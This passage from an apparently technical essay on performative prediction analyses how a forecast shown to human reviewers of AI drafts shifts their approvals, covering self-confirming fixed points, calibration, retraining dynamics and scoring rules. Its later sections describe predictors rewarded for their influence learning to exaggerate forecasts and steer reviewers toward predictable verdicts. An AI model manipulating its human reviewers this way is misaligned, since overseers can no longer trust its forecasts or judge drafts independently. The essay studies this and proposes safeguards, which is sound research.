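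A small change in the reviewer can also remove fixed points. Suppose new guidelines make this reviewer 2.3 points less likely to approve, whatever the forecast. The upper part of the curve then drops just below the diagonal, the fixed points at 60% and 90% disappear, and the only self-confirming forecast left is about 7%. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes the same behaviour in the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of crowds, in which a slight shift in average preferences can greatly change what the crowd does. The notes also point out that when Simon's elections had several fixed points, a pollster whom voters believed might have been able to choose the winner and still publish an accurate poll. Before the new guidelines, a developer with this reviewer has the same choice between approval and rejection.

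Having more than one fixed point is less likely when some judges are contrarians. Suppose a developer assigns drafts at random to a pool of reviewers, eight in nine of whom follow the curve above while the rest approve with probability 1 − p. The slope of the pool's combined curve then stays just below 1, so there is only one self-confirming forecast, at about 28%. Palacio-Vera finds something similar in a model of people who react to what they expect others to do. When everyone copies the majority, as in a bank run, expectations fulfil themselves, and a public forecast that people fully believe can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible. When enough people do the opposite of the majority, the forecaster can find a stable outcome.

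### A reviewer who wants to prove the forecast wrong

Now suppose the screen shows "will approve" or "will reject" instead of a percentage, and the reviewer is determined to do the opposite. Neither forecast can come true. In Simon's diagram, the response is two points in opposite corners of the square, with no line between them to cross the diagonal.

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, called such a person a contrapredictive. By his definition, a contrapredictive must value surprising the forecaster more than any difference between the options. That would be odd in a reviewer who cares about the drafts, but less odd in one who suspects the system is there to take their job.

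Scriven argued that hiding the forecast may not help. Suppose the reviewer knows everything the forecaster knows and can do the same calculation. If that information implied that the reviewer would approve, the reviewer would work this out and reject, so the information can't have implied a correct forecast. The proof is valid, but its conditions are hard to meet, because a reviewer usually can't reproduce a neural network's forecast without running the same network.

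Scriven proposed an experiment to show that he could do the opposite of any forecast. Someone predicts aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Even if the predictor only guesses, each guess has an even chance of being what an all-knowing psychologist would have said. After ten defied guesses, the chance that Scriven never defied the correct prediction is about one in a thousand.

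Scriven thought that a contrarian could defeat percentage forecasts too, because someone told that they would choose a certain way r% of the time could do so (100 − r)% of the time instead. This strategy fails at r = 50, where the contrarian does exactly what the forecast said. The contrarian is responding like the earlier reviewer with f(p) = 1 − p, so Simon's theorem applies. To defeat every percentage, the contrarian's response has to jump as the forecast changes, for instance by approving every draft when the forecast is below 50% and none when it is 50% or more.

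With only two verdicts, a third person can easily predict even this reviewer, who always does the opposite of the forecast on the screen. Scriven noted that a contrarian with n options can defeat at most n − 1 forecasters who make different predictions. If one forecaster says "approve" and another says "reject", one of them will be right whichever verdict the reviewer gives.

The neuroscientist Donald MacKay made a related argument in 1960. According to Scriven, MacKay held that people cannot believe a prediction of their own choice, whoever makes it, so no single account of the choice is true for everyone. The reviewer with three fixed points illustrates part of this, even though the reviewer is not trying to defy the forecast. An observer who keeps quiet can truthfully put the chance of approval at 47.6%, but this stops being true once the reviewer reads it. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are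 both false while hidden, but either becomes true if the reviewer sees it.

### Responses that jump

Critics of the 1954 theorem have mostly attacked its assumption of continuity. In a 1998 letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John Barrow wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He is right about yes-or-no forecasts, but the theorem works with the probability of a verdict, which is continuous. Rounding the forecast to a whole percentage makes little difference, creating an error of at most about 0.3 percentage points at the fixed points of the running example.

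A stronger objection is that people's reactions do jump. Henshel (1995), in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, criticised the theorem from the viewpoint of social psychology. Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2026), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, cite him for the view that continuous reactions are socially unrealistic and the theorem therefore rarely applies. Scriven had already described a plausible jump in elections, where the winner changes at exactly 50%. Some of a candidate's supporters might switch sides as soon as a poll shows the candidate winning. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

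Only a downward jump can take the response from above the diagonal to below it without touching it, so if all the jumps are upward, at least one self-confirming forecast remains. The response jumps up when a reviewer suddenly starts trusting forecasts above 90%, or leans towards "approve" as soon as the forecast passes 50%. A merely deferential reviewer will therefore always have a self-confirming forecast, however abruptly their trust changes.

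But downward jumps don't require a defiant reviewer. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold. A company could similarly tell its reviewers to read a draft more slowly whenever the forecast is below 50%. If slow reading settles many of their doubts, they might approve 60% of the drafts they read slowly and 40% of the rest. Any forecast below 50% then leads to 60% approvals and any other forecast leads to 40%, so no forecast is right.

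A forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising. If the screen shows 49% on a random half of the drafts and 51% on the other half, reviewers approve 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. The average forecast and the average approval rate are both 50%. Checking the two groups separately reveals that each forecast was wrong by 11 percentage points, but pooling all forecasts between 45% and 55% hides these errors because they cancel out.

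The same trick works on the contrarian with yes-or-no forecasts. If the forecaster tosses a coin to decide which verdict to announce, the share of "approve" forecasts matches the share of approvals, even though every forecast is false.

### Calibrated forecasts for any response

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the drafts with a forecast of 70% are approved. Perdomo guarantees a version of calibration, even if the response jumps any number of times in either direction. The forecaster can achieve this by showing forecasts and recording the verdicts, without knowing the response function. Palacio-Vera had identified the need to know that function as the main practical obstacle to Grunberg and Modigliani's forecast.

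Perdomo defines accuracy by a list of tests. Each test gives every case a weight between −1 and 1, based on the draft and the forecast. The forecaster passes a test if the weighted average of verdict minus forecast is close to zero, counting an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0. A test that gives every case a weight of 1 checks only that forecasts and verdicts agree on average, which is all Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon asked for. A test that gives a weight of 1 to drafts about refunds and 0 to all others checks that they agree on average for refunds. Passing a collection of such tests is called multicalibration.

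The proof replaces the reviewer with an opponent in a repeated game. In each round, the forecaster announces a forecast, and the opponent sees it and picks whichever verdict will do the most damage. Existing methods for this game keep the total error on every test growing only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average error shrinks towards zero. These methods also work for the reviewer, whose responses, however strange, can't be harder to handle than those of an opponent who can choose any verdict.

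One such method, K29, comes from Vladimir Vovk and colleagues. Before each forecast, it adds up its past errors for each number it could announce, giving more weight to errors from similar drafts and from forecasts close to that number. It then announces the number at which this weighted sum is zero, so that past overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If no such number exists, it announces 0 or 1, depending on the direction of the past errors.

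Vovk's K29 method finds the zero with the same argument as Simon's pencil, because a continuous quantity that is positive at one end and negative at the other must be zero somewhere in between. In K29, that quantity is the weighted sum of past errors. Simon had to assume that the reviewer responds smoothly to the forecast, but K29 needs only a smooth measure of how similar two forecasts are, which the developer can choose.

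To get a predictor for future use, Perdomo runs the game with real people for n rounds and keeps every version of the predictor. For each new draft, the system picks one of these versions at random and shows its forecast. This step assumes that reviewers keep responding to forecasts in the same way, so the guarantee could fail if they learn to distrust the system.

The guarantee also needs a lot of data. For ten tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's bound on the average error is about 12 percentage points after 10,000 verdicts and about 1.2 points after a million. An average error of 1.2 points over all drafts still allows an error of 12 points on a topic that makes up a tenth of them. These are worst-case limits, and the actual errors could be much smaller.

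Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a predictor that passes the right tests is performatively stable, at least relative to a chosen set of other predictors. Earlier proofs that a developer could reach a stable predictor assumed that people's response to predictions was smooth. He points out that the records of such a predictor can make it look as if it forecast very well without influencing people.

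### A calibrated forecaster with the worst accuracy

Perdomo's negative result uses an example in which the judge defers almost completely to the forecast. The approval rate is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. As the forecast passes 50%, the approval rate drops from 51% to just over 49%. It jumps over the diagonal, the line where the approval rate equals the forecast, so no forecast confirms itself.

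A randomised forecaster can make its error as small as desired on a test whose weights change only gradually with the forecast. For example, it could show 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The approval rates are then 51% and 49.1%, so the average forecast and the average approval rate are both 50.05%. The test gives the two forecasts nearly equal weight, so their errors nearly cancel, and moving the forecasts closer together shrinks the remaining error. A test that sharply separated 50% from 50.1% would still find an error of about one point in each, which is why Perdomo's result covers only tests that are continuous in the forecast.

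Accuracy is a different matter. Take the squared difference between the forecast and the verdict. For a forecast p of 50% or less, its average is 0.01 + 0.98p − p², and forecasts above 50% mirror those below:

| Forecast | Approval rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.098 |
| 25% | 26% | 0.1925 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 74% | 0.1925 |
| 90% | 89% | 0.098 |
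| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

The calibrated forecaster has close to the highest error, though forecasts of 49% and 51% are slightly worse, at 0.2501. A predictor rewarded for low error, with its influence on the reviewer counted, would move its forecast to one of the two ends of the range.

The example is less serious than it sounds, because every forecast in the table is within one point of the truth. Requiring exact calibration rules out all of them and leaves only random mixtures of forecasts around 50%. A developer who tolerated an error of one point could use any forecast on the scale, and would need about 10,000 reviews to notice the error in a forecast of 50%. The calibrated forecaster is so inaccurate because it keeps an almost completely deferential reviewer undecided.

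The reviewer with three self-confirming forecasts responds to forecasts without jumps, but calibration still doesn't determine what happens to the drafts. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all pass every calibration test, as does any mixture of them, even though the average squared error is 0.09 at 10% and 90% and 0.24 at 60%. A predictor could randomly split a batch of identical drafts, show the reviewer 10% for one half and 90% for the other, and be perfectly calibrated, even though the random split determined which drafts the reviewer would probably reject.

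## Where retraining on observed verdicts ends up

When a reviewer has several self-confirming forecasts, calibration can't distinguish between them, so in practice the training procedure determines which one the predictor learns. Usually a developer shows forecasts, collects the verdicts and fits the predictor to them as if the forecasts had not influenced them. With a deferential reviewer, repeating this leads to a self-confirming forecast, and which one depends mostly on the initial forecast.

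### One round at a time

Researchers call this procedure *repeated risk minimisation*, or repeated retraining. In round t the developer shows the forecast p(t) on a large batch of similar drafts, and the reviewer approves a share f(p(t)) of them. The developer then looks for the forecast that would have scored best on those verdicts, which are now fixed data. Under any strictly proper score, that is the observed approval rate. The next forecast is therefore the approval rate that the last one produced, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out:

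p(t+1) = f(p(t))

For the reviewer with self-confirming forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, two starts only ten points apart lead to opposite ends of the scale:

| Round | Starting at 55% | Starting at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 52.3% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 50.5% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 10.4% | 88.7% |

When the forecast is between 10% and 60%, the actual approval rate is lower than the forecast, so each refit lowers the forecast. Between 60% and 90%, the approval rate is higher than the forecast, so each refit raises it. The set of starting points that lead to an endpoint is called its *basin of attraction*. The basin of 10% is everything below 60%, and the basin of 90% is everything above 60%.

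A forecast of exactly 60% would not change, but no other starting forecast leads to 60%. The slope at 60% is 1.225, so a small gap between the forecast and 60% grows by more than a fifth each round. A forecast that starts at 60.1% still takes about 19 rounds to move five points away, and until then the developer sees an accurate forecast that barely changes. The fall from 55% to 10% is also easy to overlook, because the forecast never misses by more than 5.4 points along the way.

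Retraining converges to a fixed point if the response is continuous and approvals never fall as the forecast rises. If the second forecast is higher than the first, the third is at least as high as the second, and so on, so the forecasts approach a limit, which must be a fixed point. The same argument applies if the second forecast is lower. With a contrarian reviewer, the forecast can cycle forever, as it did between 80% and 20% for the reviewer with f(p) = 1 − p.

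### Deference preserves early mistakes

The averaging reviewer, with unaided approval rate j and weight w on the forecast, has only one endpoint as long as w is below 1. Substituting f(p) = (1 − w)j + wp into the retraining rule gives

p(t+1) − j = w(p(t) − j)

so each round multiplies the remaining error by w. Suppose the reviewer would approve 60% of drafts unaided, the first forecast is 90%, and each round covers 1,000 drafts:

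| Weight on the forecast | Rounds until the forecast is within 1 point of 60% | Extra approvals along the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4 | about 160 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 300 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 2,700 |
| 0.99 | 339 | 29,700 |
| 1 | never | no limit |

A company that retrained every three months would need more than eight years to correct the mistake at w = 0.9. At a slope of about 0.35, the highest measured in the experiments, it would need a year.

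Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies outcomes of the same form. Each outcome is the sum of a "stable signal", which doesn't depend on the model, and a multiple of the model's prediction. For the averaging reviewer, the signal is (1 − w)j and the multiplier is w. Hardt proves that the influence of the starting point still dies away if the reviewer's standards and deference change over time, as long as w stays clearly below 1. The forecast may then never settle, but forecasts from two predictors with different starting points will converge to each other.

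Hardt also offers a shortcut, which is to estimate w from the ratio of successive changes in the forecast. If the forecasts are 90%, 87% and 84.3%, the second change is 0.9 times the first, so w is 0.9. The developer can then solve for j and get 60% after two rounds instead of 33 rounds. This works only if the measured approval rates are almost exact. With 10,000 reviews per round, the standard error of the estimate of w is about 0.17, too large to distinguish a weight of 0.9 from a weight of 1, or complete deference. Showing a forecast of 20% on one batch and 90% on another, with 10,000 reviews of each, would reduce the standard error to about 0.01.

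If the model's influence is too strong for ordinary retraining to converge, Hardt suggests adding a penalty for large predictions. A developer could adapt this to the reviewer with three fixed points by penalising forecasts for straying from the unaided rate of 47.6%. With squared error and a penalty weighted half as heavily as the error, retraining settles on a forecast of 38% wherever it starts. But the reviewer then approves only 33% of the drafts, so the error persists. Oesterheld and colleagues object to penalties of this kind because they make a scoring rule improper. The predictor could then score better by misreporting, even if the reviewer never saw its forecasts.

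### What guarantees a single endpoint

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved the basic convergence theorem, which applies to models with any number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It depends on these quantities:

- *Sensitivity*, ε, is the most that the outcomes can shift per unit change in the parameters. The shift is an earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
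- *Strong convexity*, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. A high value means that the best setting is sharply defined.
- *Smoothness*, β, is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any start, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. To prove this, suppose the model changes by an amount d. The data then shift by at most εd, and because the loss is smooth, its slope changes by at most εβd. Because the loss has curvature γ, the best setting moves by at most εβd/γ in response.

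For a single forecast scored by squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the largest absolute slope of f, so the condition is that ε is below 1. The reviewer with three fixed points has a maximum slope of about 1.245, so the theorem does not apply.

The theorem's condition can also be far stricter than necessary. With cross-entropy loss and forecasts between 5% and 95%, γ is about 1.1 and β is 400, so the theorem covers only slopes below 0.003. But cross-entropy comes from a strictly proper score, so retraining still follows p(t+1) = f(p(t)), and any slope below 1 is enough for it to converge.

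Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Without strong convexity, it can fail however weak the model's influence is. Suppose a developer gives a forecast p a score of p if the reviewer approves the draft and 1 − p if the reviewer rejects it. This score is linear in p, so the best forecast is 1 when the approval rate is above one half and 0 when it is below. If the reviewer approves 49.5% of drafts after a forecast of 1 and 50.5% after a forecast of 0, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, even though the slope of the response is only −0.01.

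In one example without smoothness, the loss has a sharp corner, and retraining makes the model jump between two distant settings. If verdicts respond too strongly to the predictions, retraining with squared error can make the predictions diverge to infinity. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so a steep response leads instead to several possible endpoints or an endless alternation.

A unique endpoint isn't necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives cases where the only stable model has the highest loss of any model when each is scored on the outcomes it produces. The same happens with an averaging reviewer who has an unaided rate of 50% and gives the forecast a weight above one half, because retraining ends at a forecast of 50%, which makes the verdicts hardest to predict.

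Neural networks violate the theorem's assumptions because their loss isn't convex in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by stating its conditions in terms of predictions, which suits a reviewer who sees the forecast but not the parameters. Under these conditions, retraining converges to unique predictions, or at least comes close to them. For a yes-or-no verdict with squared error and approval rates between 10% and 90%, the conditions amount to a slope below about 0.3. Most of the measured slopes, which range from 0.08 to 0.35, are below that limit, but most of them are for ratings rather than approvals.

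Researchers have since extended the convergence results to predictors that learn from one outcome at a time, to several developers influencing the same people, and to people who adapt gradually. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* and find that most experiments simulate people's reactions. They know of no project that has built a dataset by deploying many models and recording the real response to each. They also consider repeated retraining practical only when data are easy to collect. Reviewers should be easier to study than most people in this literature, because a forecast changes the verdict on a draft but not the draft itself.

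### Small steps and stop-gradients

Developers of large models usually adjust them a little after each batch instead of refitting them completely. In *repeated gradient descent*, the developer takes one small step per round in the direction that would have improved the score on the latest verdicts. With the quadratic score, whose slope is 4(q − p), the rule is

p(t+1) = p(t) + 4α[f(p(t)) − p(t)]

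where α is the learning rate. At α = 0.05, the forecast moves a fifth of the way towards the approval rate it has just produced. From 55% it therefore moves to 54.8%, instead of the 53.8% that full retraining gives.

This rule treats the approval rate as a constant, although it depends on the forecast. Programmers can do the same in software with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to hold a quantity fixed while calculating how the score would change. Ordinary training on recorded verdicts does not need this instruction, because a recorded "approve" is already a constant. If the approval rate were not held fixed, the calculation would include an extra term for the forecast's effect on the verdict, and the predictor would learn to use that effect.

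Oesterheld and colleagues show that with a stop-gradient and a score that curves in every direction, the step is zero at fixed points and nowhere else, except possibly at the edges of the scale. They also prove that if the curvature of the score at a fixed point lies between γ and β, and the slope of the response there is below γ/β in size, then sufficiently small steps from a nearby start converge to that point. A yes-or-no forecast can move in only one direction, so γ and β are equal and the slope only has to be below 1 in size. This condition holds at the attracting fixed points at 10% and 90%, but not at the repelling one at 60%.

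With three or more possible verdicts, the limit on the response depends on the choice of score. The quadratic score curves equally in every direction, so the limit is still 1. The logarithmic score curves much more sharply for rare verdicts than for common ones, which makes the limit stricter.

Small steps can stop a contrarian from sending the forecast back and forth. With f(p) = 1 − p, moving halfway towards the observed rate takes a forecast of 80% to 50%, where it stays. But for the reviewer with three fixed points, small steps only slow the forecast's movement. It still falls when the approval rate is below it and rises when the rate is above it, so 60% still divides the forecasts that end up at the lowest fixed point from those that end up at the highest.

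Oesterheld and colleagues warn that developers can accidentally undo the effect of a stop-gradient. If developers compare learning algorithms by the total score each earns when reviewers can see its forecasts, they will favour the ones that steer reviewers towards predictable verdicts.

### When chance decides

So far the batches have been large enough for the observed approval rate to equal f(p). With 100 reviews per round, a rate near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points. Sampling errors in the first few rounds matter most, because every later round magnifies them. By a rough calculation, a process that starts at 65% with batches of this size has about a one in four chance of ending at 10% instead of 90%. With 1,000 reviews per round, the chance falls to about 1%. A process that starts at 60% has close to an even chance of ending at either rate, however large the batches are.

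Chance also matters if the developer keeps every verdict and refits the predictor to the whole record. The forecast is then the share of approvals so far. If that share is x, the reviewer approves the next draft with probability f(x). This process is a generalised Pólya urn. In the original version, someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing balls of two colours and puts it back with another of the same colour. In the generalised version, the chance of adding a red ball can be any function of the current share of red.

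The main result, from *The trace-reinforced ants process does not find shortest paths* (2021), is that if the function is smooth, the share converges with probability 1 to a fixed point where the slope is at most 1. Chance can determine which one. For the reviewer with three fixed points, the share must converge to 10% or 90%. According to *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026), this also holds if the urn starts with extra balls of the other colour. A backlog of old rejections can therefore change how likely each endpoint is, but not which endpoints are possible.

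The share can't settle at 60% because the verdicts there are still random and keep pushing it to one side or the other. *Generalized Polya urns via stochastic approximation* (2010) rules out settling at unstable points for this reason. *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns* (2015), which applies the model to experiments where people vote one after another, finds that the colour of the first ball strongly affects the outcome when there are several stable points. If a developer starts with an empty record, the first few drafts that happen to come up could therefore strongly affect the final approval rate.

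These results describe an endless process, and the share of approvals can take very long to move because each new verdict changes it less than the one before. Suppose the record starts with 1,000 verdicts, 55% of them approvals. Ignoring sampling noise, the share takes about 18,000 verdicts to fall to 50% and more than 18 million to reach 20%. If the model trained only on the newest 1,000 verdicts, the share would fall below 20% after 11 rounds, or 11,000 verdicts.

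Keeping old verdicts in the record also makes early errors last longer with an averaging reviewer. At w = 0.9, the record must become 1,024 times as long to halve the error. If 90% of the first 1,000 verdicts were approvals and the reviewer's own approval rate is 60%, the forecast will still be about 75% after a million verdicts.

On the other hand, training on the whole record prevents the alternation that makes ordinary retraining fail. For example, the reviewers approve 60% of drafts when the forecast is below 50%, because they read those drafts more slowly, and 40% otherwise. If the developer trains only on the latest batch, the forecast alternates between 60% and 40% and is always 20 points off, whereas training on every batch keeps it near 50%.

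*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a general version of this. The result covers any learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If the developer keeps every version of the model and picks one at random for each prediction, the mixture becomes stable however people respond. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the verdicts the mixture produced.

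Farina and Perdomo contrast this with the search for a single stable model. Above the threshold in the convergence theorem, that problem is PPAD-complete, so computer scientists don't expect any fast algorithm to solve it in general. The difficulty comes from having many interacting numbers. With one forecast and a continuous response, a developer can find a stable forecast by testing the middle of the range, checking whether the approval rate is above or below the forecast, and repeating the test on the half that contains a stable point.

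Their guarantee doesn't determine the verdict either, because the random split between forecasts of 10% and 90%, which passes every calibration test, is also a stable mixture.

### Where the first forecast comes from

The natural starting point for retraining is a model trained on judgements people made before the system existed. Perdomo and colleagues start this way in one of their simulations, using the best model for the pre-deployment data. This is ideal for the averaging reviewer, because the first forecast is the unaided rate. That rate is already the fixed point, so retraining doesn't change it.

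For the reviewer with three fixed points, the same sensible starting forecast leads to a bad result. The unaided rate of 47.6% is in the basin of attraction of the 10% fixed point, so every round of retraining lowers the forecast, and after ten rounds it is below 11%. The reviewer now rejects about nine drafts in ten, even though the predictor began with a correct estimate of the reviewer's own opinion.

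Old judgements may also come from different people or different work. If the company trained its first model on the records of a more lenient team that approved 65% of drafts, the same reviewer would end up approving 90%. A predictor built on a general language model might start from what that model has learned about people's tastes, which is even harder to check.

The starting forecast can also differ between drafts because of a quirk in the training data. Suppose the first model gives 62% to drafts that open with the customer's name and 58% to the rest for this reason alone. Suppose too that the reviewer doesn't care about the greeting and responds to forecasts in the same way for both kinds of draft. After about twenty rounds of retraining, the forecasts will be close to 90% and 10%, and they will be accurate. The greeting now predicts the verdict, so a developer who checks the records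 will conclude that the reviewer cares about it.

A temporary change in the reviewer can have the same lasting effect as a different starting forecast. Suppose the forecast has settled at 90% when the company introduces stricter guidelines, which lower the approval rate by 5 percentage points at every forecast. Retraining pulls the forecast down to 63% after eight rounds and 59% after nine. If the company withdraws the guidelines after the eighth round, the forecast climbs back to 90%. If it waits one round longer, the forecast keeps falling to 10%, even though the reviewer again responds exactly as they did before the guidelines.

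## When the predictor is rewarded for its own influence

Retraining on recorded verdicts leads to a self-confirming forecast because each refit treats the latest verdicts as fixed. Some training methods instead reward a forecast for the score it gets after the reviewer has read it. If a reviewer who sees the forecast p approves at the rate f(p), the forecast's average score is S(p, f(p)). The best forecast under these methods is the one with the highest such score, called the performatively optimal forecast.

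### Why a predictable reviewer earns a higher score

With the quadratic score, the average splits into a part for predictability and a part for error:

S(p, f(p)) = f(p)² + (1 − f(p))² − 2(p − f(p))²

The last term is the penalty for a wrong forecast. The other two depend only on how the reviewer behaves. They add up to 0.5 if the reviewer approves half the drafts, 0.82 if the reviewer approves nine in ten, and 1 if the verdict is always the same. A predictor that influences the reviewer can therefore raise its score by making the reviewer more predictable, even if its forecasts become somewhat less accurate.

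Under every strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster's average score is highest when the true approval rate is at one end of the scale, or at either end. Suppose the true rate is 90% for half the drafts and 10% for the rest. One forecaster knows which drafts are which, and another says 50% for all of them. The first must score higher on average, because the second misstates every rate. But half of all the drafts are approved, so the second gets the same average score as an honest forecaster would on drafts that all had a true rate of 50%. The honest scores at 90% and 10% must therefore average more than the honest score at 50%. The same argument works for any pair of rates, so a graph of the honest score against the true rate curves upwards and peaks at one or both ends.

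*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes the resulting incentive to make outcomes more extreme, and repeats the bleakest version of the worry, that dead people are more predictable than living ones. With a reviewer, the likelier harm is that drafts pass or fail because the forecast looked certain.

### The best forecast for two reviewers

Take the averaging reviewer, who has an unaided approval rate j and gives the forecast a weight w. Substituting this response into the score and setting its slope to zero gives

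(1 − w)(j − p) + w(p − ½) = 0

The first term pulls the forecast towards the unaided rate, and the second pushes it away from 50%. Solving for p gives the best forecast, p = j + w(j − ½)/(1 − 2w), provided that w is below one half and the answer lies between 0 and 1. For a reviewer who approves 60% of drafts unaided, the results are:

| Weight on the forecast | Best forecast | Resulting approval rate | Average score |
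|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 61.25% | 0.5225 |
| 0.35 | 71.7% | 64.1% | 0.528 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.536 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.600 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 96% | 0.920 |

An honest forecast of 60% would be exactly right in every row and score 0.52. Exaggerating adds almost nothing to that score at a weight of 0.25, but the incentive to exaggerate grows quickly as the weight rises. At a weight of about 0.44, the highest-scoring forecast reaches 100%, which is 22 points too high. At higher weights the error shrinks because the reviewer follows the forecast more closely.

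The forecast shifts approval rates most for borderline drafts. At a weight of 0.5, a draft that the reviewer would otherwise approve 51% of the time gets a forecast of 100%, which raises its approval rate to 75.5%. A draft they would otherwise approve 49% of the time gets a forecast of 0%, which lowers its rate to 24.5%. The gap between the two drafts grows from 2 percentage points to 51.

The influence measured in the joke experiment might be enough for this. Under the earlier bell-curve conversion from ratings to approvals, the best forecast for a draft that would otherwise be approved 50% of the time is about 98% or 2%. Showing 98% would raise the approval rate to about 76%.

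The reviewer with self-confirming forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% gives these scores:

| Forecast | Approval rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The best forecast is 100%, which is not self-confirming. With the logarithmic score, the best forecast falls to about 97%, because a single rejection after a forecast of 100% carries an infinite penalty. The reviewer then approves about 94% of drafts.

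A predictor that improves in small steps may not find the best forecast overall. Suppose it is rewarded by the quadratic score and each step accounts for the forecast's effect on the reviewer. If its forecast starts above about 52%, it rises to 100%. If it starts lower, it ends near 3%, where the reviewer approves about 8% of drafts. From a starting forecast of 55%, ordinary retraining leads to 10% approval, while training that accounts for the forecast's effect leads to almost 95%.

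### How inaccurate the best forecast can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the response function is drawn at random from a smooth, spread-out distribution, there is zero probability that the optimal forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

This is because moving the forecast slightly away from a fixed point barely changes the error penalty, which grows with the square of the error. The reviewer's predictability changes in direct proportion to the move, so a small step in the right direction raises the expected score. The exceptions are fixed points where the reviewer doesn't respond to small changes, or where the honest score is flat, which for the quadratic score is at exactly 50%. The ends of the scale can also be exceptions, because with a completely deferential reviewer, a forecast of 100% is both accurate and optimal.

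They also limit how large the error can be. For a yes-or-no forecast, it is at most the slope of the response multiplied by the slope of the honest score and divided by that score's curvature. With the quadratic score this comes to

error ≤ slope of the response × distance of the forecast from 50%

The error is therefore at most half the slope. That limit is 4 percentage points at a slope of 0.08, the smallest in the experiments, and 17.5 points at 0.35, the largest. The error reaches 17.5 points for a reviewer who would approve 73% of drafts unaided, because the best forecast for them is 100% and they approve 82.5% after seeing it. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations, the error reached the limit for some reviewers at every slope up to 0.5.

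The error is always an exaggeration with a deferential reviewer, but it is an understatement with a contrarian one, because a bold forecast would make the contrarian harder to predict. For example, if a reviewer's unaided approval rate is 60% and w is −0.5, the best forecast is 57.5%, and the reviewer approves 61.25% of drafts.

Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear responses for forecasts with five possible outcomes and dropped 52 because the calculation took more than two minutes. The average error in the remaining 948 runs was 0.100, measured as the straight-line distance between two sets of five probabilities. Moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another would produce the same distance. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. The error depended more on the location of the fixed point than on the strength of the forecast's influence, so a developer can't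 judge the danger from the reviewer's deference alone.

### Whether a different score would help

For yes-or-no forecasts, the developer can make the error as small as they like by using a different scoring rule, provided they know the maximum slope of the reviewer's response to the forecast. The error depends on the slope of the honest score divided by its curvature, and an exponential curve keeps that ratio small everywhere.

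The drawback is that an exponential rule penalizes some mistakes far more than others. Suppose the response slope is at most 0.35 and the developer wants an error of at most 1 point. The penalty for the same small mistake is then about 40 million times as large near 75% as near 25%, so a model trained on this score would have almost no incentive to be accurate at the low end. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that achieves such small errors must have penalties that vary exponentially in this way. The rule also still favors some fixed points over others. If there are several, the forecast that scores best will be close to either the highest or the lowest.

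Even this fix fails when there are three or more possible verdicts. If a reviewer can approve a draft, reject it or send it back, the developer cannot make the error as small as they like by choosing a suitable proper scoring rule. When influence is low, the error they have to tolerate grows at least in proportion to it. An exponential score works for a single probability because it only has to curve sharply along a line. The possible values of three probabilities form a triangle, and no score can curve sharply enough, relative to its slope, in every direction.

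These results cover scores calculated from one outcome per forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes scoring an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the outcomes it produces. For approvals, a developer could get such an estimate by showing the same draft and forecast p to two reviewers, picked at random from the same pool and working separately. If y₁ and y₂ are their verdicts, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the penalty (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages (p − f(p))², which is the squared error with no bonus for predictable verdicts.

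At a weight of 0.5, the honest forecast of 60% would have an average penalty of 0 and the forecast of 100% a penalty of 0.04, the reverse of their order under the quadratic score. The method extends to three verdicts, but it doubles the reviewing work. It also gives every fixed point a penalty of zero, so it can't help a developer choose between 10% and 90% approval.

### Where the reward for influence could come from

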